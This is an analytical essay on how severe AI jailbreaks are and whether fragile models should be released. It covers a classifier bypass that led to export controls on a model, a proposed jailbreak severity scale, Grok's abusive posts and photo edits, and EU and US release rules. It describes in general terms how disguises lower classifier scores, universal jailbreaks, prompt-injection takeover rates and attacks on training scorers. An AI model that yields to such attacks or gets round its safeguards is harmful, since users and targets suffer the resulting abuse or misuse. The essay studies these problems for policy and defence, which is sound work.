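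The margin is easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose that a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 1, and that truly harmful requests score at least h = 0.8. If the classifier blocks everything above a threshold t, the margin is

h − t

With t = 0.7, the margin is 0.1. If an attacker disguises a harmful request and lowers its score by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6, the classifier lets it through. With t = 0.4, the margin is 0.4, and the classifier still blocks the disguised request. The same disguise would now only help with milder requests. For example, a harmless request that would normally score 0.55 would fall to 0.35 and get through.

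According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers did something similar when they got Fable 5 to do a task that the classifiers normally block as a precaution. Anthropic distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak. A wide margin does little to stop a universal jailbreak. In the example, a method that lowered every score by 0.6 would get harmful requests past either threshold.

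Real classifiers also make mistakes, so no score separates harmless requests from harmful ones this neatly. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because much of it is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, even though security professionals have legitimate reasons for exploit development. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk dual use falls between these and includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic wants to allow most of this work but still blocks a large fraction of it.

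Defenders bear much of the burden of Fable 5's refusals. In their open letter, the security experts wrote that the refusals had become "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day", and people reported that the model wouldn't do basic defensive tasks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes asking Fable 5 to help find research on jailbreaks and being switched to Opus 4.8.

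Switching models makes a false refusal less annoying because the user still gets an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is safe. Franco later got harmful answers about cybersecurity much more often from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5, so the arrangement makes sense only because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

### A new classifier for an old ability

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The model may still answer in the rest, but Anthropic says those answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

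The 99% figure applies only to one technique, which Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had found the model too restrictive even before this change.

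If, as Anthropic argued, the technique produced only routine defensive work that many other models will do, blocking it adds almost no security, and even a few false refusals would outweigh the benefit. The classifier is easier to justify if the government was right to worry that the technique could unlock more than Amazon's examples showed. It may also have been a condition for lifting the controls. Lutnick said that his department had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), but he did not say what standard the model had met.

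### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The idea comes from CVSS, a system used for about two decades to rate ordinary software vulnerabilities.

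Anthropic would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different attacks the same method helps with | Works on a single vulnerability | Works across many targets and tasks |
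| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the method | Takes months of specialist work, or its finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of skill. The capability gain is lower if an attacker needs to be an expert hacker to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, while the score for ease is lower if the attacker needs to be an expert at prompting models.

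The four scores add up to one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

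One rule overrides the addition. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This follows from a simple estimate of the harm that a jailbreak adds:

added harm = number of attacks × (harm per attack with the jailbreak − harm per attack without it)

When an attacker could do the same damage with other tools, the bracket is zero and the number of attacks doesn't matter. (A jailbreak that makes more people attempt attacks would add harm in another way, but Anthropic counts savings in skill and time as capability gain.)

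The scale adds its factors, though, instead of multiplying them as the formula does. A jailbreak that helps attackers very little could still get a fairly high total if it is broad, easy and public. One that gives expert-level help with a single target could get a low total if it is hard to use and few people know about it. Anthropic lets reviewers raise a level when the total is too low, and specifically mentions narrow methods that reveal a serious new flaw in widely used software. Reviewers can't lower a level, so nothing corrects a total that is too high.

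According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass provided little or no capability gain. With no gain, it would have been rated CJS-0, the least urgent level, yet it led to the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. The government could have rated it differently on the same scale if it believed that the bypass worked on harder flaws. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they would still have lacked the experiment needed to settle the disagreement.

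### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of programs use, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

In a hypothetical case, somebody jailbreaks a capable model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knows about it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, so the capability gain is large. If the jailbreak works only for this one vulnerability, breadth scores zero, but reviewers could still raise the level because the answer is so dangerous.

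If somebody used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the capability gain would be zero, because every security scanner can now detect Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even though the model behaved the same way both times.

A jailbreak's level can therefore fall without anybody fixing it. That is sensible if a company is deciding which weakness to repair first, but it also means that somebody has to keep checking what other models can do and update the rating.

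Comparing a jailbroken model with other available tools becomes a problem when every developer does it. Suppose five companies each sell a model that will help with the same crime once jailbroken. Each can truthfully say that its own jailbreak provides no capability gain, because a criminal could use one of the other four models. But if all five companies fixed their models, the criminal could not get this help from any of them. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is therefore a good argument against the government's withdrawal of Fable 5 alone, but a much weaker argument against requiring the same improvement from every developer. Models with public weights limit what such a requirement could achieve.

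### Who should do the scoring

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent standards organization run it. It also warns against relying on severity scores alone. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to fix software flaws, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether attackers could reach the affected system. The government has since replaced that policy.

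CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. They would then judge how many subjects it covers, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain the method. Reproducing the attack would have been especially useful in June, when the government and Anthropic were arguing over what one report showed.

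The industry has so far gone ahead with its own version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, which closely resemble Anthropic's criteria. Capability gain is again the most important. Getting a model to help flood a website with traffic, for example, would give an attacker little new capability, because black-market services already sell such attacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

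### What the scale makes of racial abuse

Suppose a public chatbot posts racial abuse after reading a few offensive posts, as Grok did in July 2025. The method is easy, since anyone can write an offensive post, and public, since users share screenshots of what worked. But it doesn't help a hacker, so its capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the result is CJS-0, the same level as a harmless lesson on a well-known type of database attack.

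Anthropic wrote the scale for cybersecurity and says that other kinds of jailbreak are outside its scope, so the scale doesn't show that the abuse is harmless. Kumari points out in *Explained* that the Forum's framework likewise covers attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum stresses that a score of zero means a platform should deal with a jailbreak through its usual policies and security ratings, not that the jailbreak is harmless or that a company can ignore it.

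Adding hate speech to the list of subjects wouldn't solve the problem, because the scale measures the wrong thing for abuse. A stolen password does the same damage whichever tool the thief used, so it makes sense to subtract what the thief could have done anyway. An insult harms the person who reads it. That person is no better off because other people are posting insults elsewhere. A rough estimate of the harm would be

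harm = number of replies × share that are abusive × readers per reply × harm per reader

and it has no term for what other tools can do. CNAS's proposal covers all subjects, but it would probably also rate abuse as minor, because it treats content that is already available as less serious.

The scores for ease of weaponization and discoverability also apply only when there is an attacker. They don't cover Grok's remark about a Jewish surname, which came in reply to an innocent question, without anyone having to discover a method or turn it into an attack. For such cases, a developer needs to know how often the chatbot produces abuse in normal use. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a little closer to what is needed because it reports results separately for each type of hazard, but it covers only deliberate attacks and does not estimate how much harm each bad answer causes.

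Judging abuse by capability gain is roughly right in one situation, when a user works hard to make a chatbot say something racist in a private conversation that nobody else sees. The user has gained nothing that they couldn't have typed themselves. The same words are worse when the chatbot posts them publicly, or when a child receives them after asking for help with homework. A harasser who gets a model to write thousands of personal insults has gained something, though not the hacking skill that the scale measures.

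Resilient Cyber makes the related criticism that, even for cybersecurity, the scale ignores where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a system that can change a company's live software than in a customer-service chatbot. For racial abuse, the chatbot can be the greater danger because it talks to the public all day, while a tool that only edits code has few chances to insult anyone.

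## What laws and regulators require for release

The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 under export controls, not under a law on AI safety. The main AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York don't set a level of robustness that a model must reach before release, so they would not have given the government a clear test to apply either. They require developers to test their models, manage risks and publish what they have done, but mostly leave developers to judge what is good enough.

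### Adversarial testing in the EU

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of such models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

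A developer that never attacked its own model would therefore break the law. If a developer found a universal jailbreak in testing and released the model anyway, it would have met the testing duty but might not have done enough to reduce the risk. Article 55 sets no attack success rate or number of expert hours that would settle whether it had.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include serious effects on public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread widely. A very popular chatbot that regularly abused minorities might pose such a risk.

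The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a rule about release. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the Act, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers that sign must set criteria for acceptable systemic risk and judge whether their models meet them. The detailed measures allow release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable. They also require safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, but they don't define "sufficiently".

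Each developer writes its own criteria, so two developers could find the same jailbreak and reach opposite decisions without breaching the Code. All signatories must examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether there are other risks, but hateful replies are not on the fixed list. Developers that don't sign must show the Commission that they have another adequate way of complying with Article 55.

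The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. A developer doesn't need its approval to release a model, even a fragile one, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### New York, California and Illinois

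The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment removed this ban, along with a requirement to hire an independent auditor every year. Even the original ban did not specify a required level of robustness, and a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

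The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they review those safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. By the time they release a model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played.

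A company that doesn't follow its own framework violates New York law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This makes voluntary promises enforceable. If a company's framework ruled out releasing any model that its testers could break within 100 hours, New York could penalize it for releasing one. But a company can reduce this risk by promising less at the start, or by weakening its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

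The law contains one outright ban on deployment. A large developer may not deploy a model in New York without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes a lot of harm. It covers only the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

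The bombing plans that GAO's investigators got from two chatbots would probably fall outside this definition, even if an attack killed hundreds of people, because the plans involved ordinary explosives and a person would have carried them out. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are even further from meeting it. A developer also doesn't have to report a jailbreak just because somebody has found one. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve actual harm, and the main exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

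New York's law has its own version of capability gain, which disregards the risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that the information its model gives is already in a textbook, but not that a competitor's chatbot gives it too. This avoids the weakness in Anthropic's severity scale, which lets competitors use each other's models to excuse their own.

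California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States*, a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. It does not require audits or forbid the release of a model that is easy to break. An amendment brought New York's RAISE Act much closer to SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, but these check compliance, so a company could pass by fully following weak rules. Tam mentions evaluation before deployment only among proposals in Congress.

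### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, people on X replied to photographs of women with short posts asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied without a jailbreak and posted the edited pictures publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

On 9 January, X limited the public bot's image generation to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so a day later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January. X said the same day that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Malaysia and Indonesia had restored access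 by early February, after X promised better safeguards.

The British and EU investigations relied on laws about what platforms let people see and share. X made its main change four days after Indonesia's block, but so many governments were pressing the company that it's hard to know which mattered most. The governments all acted after Grok had posted the images, and a change to the software doesn't remove copies people have saved.

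A tester could have found this problem in an afternoon by typing the kind of request that users later made. But approval before release prevents only the harms that reviewers look for, and neither New York's definition of catastrophic risk nor the four fixed risks in the EU's Code would have led a developer to try such requests.

### Approval first or control afterwards

Approval before release delays every model, including the safe ones. Control after release lets safe models out at once but exposes people to dangerous ones until somebody notices and acts. A rough calculation shows when the delay is worthwhile. Let s be the share of models that would turn out to be dangerous, q the share of those that a review would catch, and d the number of days a dangerous model would otherwise stay available. If it does harm H per day, a review prevents on average

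s × q × d × H

Each day of review forgoes a day of the benefit a typical model would provide. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 20 is dangerous, a review takes 30 days and catches half of the dangerous models, and regulators otherwise need 10 days to withdraw one. The review is then worth the delay only if a dangerous model does more than 120 times as much harm per day as a typical model does good.

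Rude replies won't reach that level, but help with a weapon that kills thousands of people might. The number of days, d, also matters. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. For those models d has no limit, so the case for a review before release is much stronger.

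The calculation favours approval because it leaves out the harm of withdrawing a model that people have come to depend on. It also assumes that reviewers finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposal for mandatory evaluations by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because CAISI could not block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The requirement's effect would then depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI could review 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, eight could reach the public without a finished review.

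### Voluntary testing and the bills in Congress

The US government already tests some models before release, but only with the developers' consent. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called this a striking turn for an administration that had promised light regulation. An executive order of 2 June set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval.

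GAO's test put more pressure on Congress to go further. Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, told reporters "We need to act now" when the results came out on 18 November. She plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Most of the relevant bills predate the report, though, and only some would require testing before release.

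| Proposal | Before release | After release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers must take part in testing by the Energy Department | Daily fines for violations | Two senators unveiled it in 2025; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must keep the ability to shut their systems down | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July |
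| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators work inside AI companies | Companies report safety incidents | One of its two authors is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews each covered model | Substantial changes need a new review | Introduced on 10 November; in two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, with outside checks | Emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline published on 19 November; no bill text yet |

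The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring approval before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model. A developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline, as in the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology criticized.

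The NSA's reviews would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so they might not cover the plans GAO described for bombs and attacks on the electricity grid. The agency would also need to decide how well a model's safeguards must work. Its testers would probably break most models, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers have, so the NSA couldn't simply recommend withholding every model that someone had broken.

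The older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to comply with a government testing programme before releasing a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if asked. However, a developer could cooperate fully and still have a fragile model, because complying with a testing programme doesn't necessarily mean passing the tests.

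The AI Kill Switch Act relies on controls that apply after release. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and Homeland Security could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. A successful test attack by GAO's investigators would probably not count, then, even though it might be the best warning available before a real attack.

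The SAFE AI Act would combine both approaches. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the Act's federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter ones. The emergency power would apply when a model poses a serious and immediate danger. That could cover a jailbreak that helps people build weapons, but probably not a chatbot that insults its users.

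Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a paper she co-wrote, Bogen also warns that the industry's proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights.

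The November elections made new legislation more likely. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even with every Democrat in favor, an override could need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers had not yet agreed on which of the main ideas to include in a final bill, or whether it should override state laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

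## The argument for blocking release, tested on the cases

Current law mostly leaves developers to decide how robust a model must be, so the case for holding back a fragile one has to rest on argument. It has four premises:

1. A cheap input, such as a few offensive posts, makes the model produce harmful output.
2. A public model receives so many inputs that some of this kind will arrive.
3. The developer can foresee this before release.
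4. It is unacceptable to release a product that will do foreseeable and preventable harm.

Therefore, the developer should not release the model.

Such inputs will almost certainly arrive. Even if only one message in a million were of this kind, a chatbot that received 100 million messages a day would get about 100 of them daily. Developers can also anticipate them. After Grok's posts of July 2025, a specialist interviewed by NPR pointed to many cases of language models producing hate speech before November 2022. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that computer security engineers are supposed to work out who might attack a system, and how, before they build it.

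The argument's weak points are the words "harmful" and "preventable". Harmful output can be anything from a swear word to a plan for a bombing. Any harm from a product is preventable in the sense that the company could decide not to sell it, but a rule against all such harm would ban cars. The last premise is plausible only if "preventable" means that the developer could remove the harm at a reasonable cost and still have a useful product. The other premises don't show that this is possible, so anyone who uses the argument also has to identify such a remedy.

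### "No model would pass"

Anthropic objected to the restrictions on Claude Fable 5, arguing that the same standard would halt every new release. The US Government Accountability Office had already written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that now ranks developers by how well their safeguards hold. It wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, as far as it knew, no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Its researchers had trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of their games. Go programs should be unusually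 hard to exploit because they are built only to beat opponents.

FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that someone would solve it later, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. If those odds are roughly right, a rule against releasing any breakable model would be a ban with no end date. But FAR.AI would have counted the problem as solved without perfect robustness, as long as nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. It would have tolerated attackers who permanently tricked systems into giving them 10% more in a trade.

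The best reply to the objection is that models differ enormously. In July 2026 FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of reliably breaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold, and that Grok's weakest subject cost an estimated $24. It also published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", made up entirely of defences that other developers already use. A developer can't easily call a harm unpreventable when two competitors prevent it. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had himself been pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

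If the standard is based on what competitors do, though, a developer can meet it without a defence that no competitor uses. FAR.AI's tests cover weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot could do well on them and still post racial abuse.

The one real advantage of a strict rule is that developers can't argue their way around it. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Under a graded rule, a developer could therefore call every break minor. The remedy is to have someone else do the grading,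 as CNAS (2026) proposes. Anthropic also accepts, in its statement of 12 June, that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

### Harm that other tools already offer

After GAO's covert test, Anthropic asked what advantage the chatbots had given the investigators over an ordinary web search. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this kind of comparison in *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology. They want developers and regulators to look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. For openly published models, they judged this risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent.

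They had published that assessment by May 2024. Anthropic has since withheld Mythos 5 from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting such flaws, so an estimate of marginal risk can go out of date quickly.

A comparison with other tools should cover benefits as well as harms. If competing chatbots give the same harmful answers as a fragile model, they probably give most of the same useful ones, so the public loses little when that model is held back. A developer that says its jailbroken model adds nothing for criminals can't also say that withdrawing it would be a disaster for everyone else, unless the developer can name something valuable that only its model does.

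FAR.AI uses the existence of other fragile models to argue for a common standard. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it wrote that "we're only as safe as the most vulnerable model".

The evidence is getting weaker for the "jailbreak tax", a drop in the quality of a model's answers after a jailbreak that some people find reassuring. The Cognitive Revolution describes ETH Zurich work in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse mathematics cut its accuracy by up to 92%, but also recent Anthropic work in which the tax had almost vanished in newer leading models. Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on the tax for safety.

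### Accidents and misuse

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argue in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that people expect the wrong thing of safety training. In their account, companies could not sell earlier language models to consumers because the models produced offensive stereotypes with hardly any encouragement, as GPT-3 did when given the first few words of a joke about two Muslims. They say safety training largely solved that problem. By the time they wrote, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, a user who wanted such output from a chatbot generally had to trick it. They call it "silly" to hold the developer responsible when the chatbot then insults that user.

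They consider safety training useless against people with some money or programming skill, because those people can retrain an open model to drop its refusals. That leaves ordinary users who occasionally do something harmful, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages. These users depend on finished products. A company can add other defences to a product, such as scanning for known attack strings, and none of the defences has to be perfect.

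If this is right, an expert's jailbreak is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is fit for release. The argument is persuasive for scams and crude abuse, which don't need the best models. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest models have, since an attacker can't get those by retraining an older one. Narayanan and colleagues also left separate filtering models out of their analysis, and much of the robustness testers have since measured comes from such filters.

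Failures caused by a few offensive posts are hard to classify as either attacks or accidents. When Grok made its remark about a Jewish surname, the person asking the question was innocent, strangers had written the posts in the thread, and the people it insulted had taken no part. A troll might call the remark a successful attack, but for the person who asked, it was an accident. The developer can't excuse itself by blaming the troll, because the people harmed hadn't tricked the model.

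Whether the person harmed chose the input is therefore a better test than whether somebody had bad intentions. An adult who spends an hour coaxing a private chatbot into an insult has little to complain about. The argument for blocking release is much stronger when the harm falls on people who didn't write the input and couldn't have avoided it. The effort needed to break the model also matters. A chatbot that turns abusive after one rude message is failing at the job Narayanan and colleagues credit safety training with doing.

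### The model or the product

Engineers who certify cars or aircraft judge a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with work on leading AI models, which usually considers what a model might do in general, such as explaining how to make a bomb.

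Narayanan and Kapoor think most questions about misuse can't be answered until someone specifies the setting. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures people to a harmful web page. The email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline. A model writes it without access to the page, so it could reliably refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails.

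The setting can also determine how fragile a model is. manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its safeguards on, against prompt injections, which are instructions placed in text a model reads while working and meant to take it over. When the model was operating a computer, automated attacks took control on the first attempt 8% of the time. In coding environments, the rate was 0.0%. A regulator therefore couldn't judge whether Sonnet 4.6 was robust without specifying the setting.

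Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept exceptions. Sexual images of children are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. With intimate images of adults, the model can't know whether the person consented. Narayanan and Kapoor still think it is reasonable to refuse all nude images, because this inconveniences users far less than refusing to write emails. By the same reasoning, Grok should have refused to undress anyone in a photograph, and a test of the model alone would have shown that it didn't.

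Judging products also raises the problem of who is responsible. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing AI agents between the developers of the models and the companies that deploy them. Developers still have to improve their models' defences against prompt injection, while deployers can isolate an agent, limit its access and watch for odd behaviour. Each side can blame the other when something goes wrong. xAI couldn't blame another company in July 2025, because it had trained Grok, written its instructions and run the public bot.

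Given this objection, the fact that a product is easy to attack is a reason to hold back that product, but its model might be acceptable elsewhere. xAI took this approach when it stopped the public bot from writing text while people could still use Grok privately.

### What an insult reveals

A separate argument treats abusive output as a symptom. It doesn't matter for this argument whether the output itself hurts anyone:

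1. A few posts can overturn the model's good behaviour.
2. Good behaviour that so little can overturn is shallow.
3. A model whose good behaviour is shallow will also fail in situations that nobody has tested.

Therefore, nobody should trust the model with more autonomy.

Research such as Kapoor and colleagues' work on the answers a model could have given supports the idea that polite refusals can be shallow. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, an informal list, adds that people have found jailbreaks that no search program has discovered, so we may not know how to test for robustness at all. It also warns that an advanced system's good values might not help if it can still misbehave erratically while controlling something important.

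The usual objection is that embarrassing output is poor evidence of danger. A developer may have put little effort into blocking crude language and much more into blocking help with weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has seen such uneven protection in practice.

How much an insult reveals depends on how often safe models produce one too. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a serious hidden weakness, and that a few offensive posts can break 90% of those. If such posts can also break 60% of the other models, a break raises the probability of a serious weakness only from 20% to 27%:

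(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

If they can break only 10% of the other models, the probability rises to 69%. While most chatbots are easy to provoke, a tester learns very little from provoking one. Provoking one will become a more serious warning sign if most developers fix the problem.

A chatbot's insults are better evidence about failures that have the same cause. If posts that a chatbot fetched from a website change how it behaves, a developer should worry about what a hostile email could do to an assistant that reads the user's inbox. Even then, attacking the assistant directly would be more informative than inferring the result from whether it is rude.

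A break also matters more in a capable model, since a weak one may not be able to do much harm even without its safeguards. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that some developers now rest the case that a model is safe on its safeguards. It casts doubt on xAI's claims of this kind because xAI's model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent, though the safeguards might have been narrow but effective. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends testing each model without its safeguards, to show how much damage a break could do, and with them, to show how hard the model is to break.

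Fragility may be most serious in the models that developers use to score other models during training, which the public never uses. Training favours whatever scores well, including tricks that fool the scorer. In the Go experiments, FAR.AI's opponent decisively beat an ordinary version of KataGo after as little as 0.3% of the amount of training KataGo had received. FAR.AI thought a well-intentioned main system that outsiders could exploit might not be dangerous at all, and was more worried about fragile scorers.

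### The cases side by side

The table compares six cases on the points that matter to these arguments.

| Case | Who wrote the input | Effort | Who bore the harm | Capability gain | Could it be reversed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Very little, at worst typing a phrase to repeat | Readers and the groups it insulted | None | Microsoft deleted tweets, but screenshots survive | Microsoft suspended it after about 16 hours |
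| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Adults who had accepted a warning | Ordinary chat | Those users and the groups it insulted | None | Meta changed some answers | Meta kept it online |
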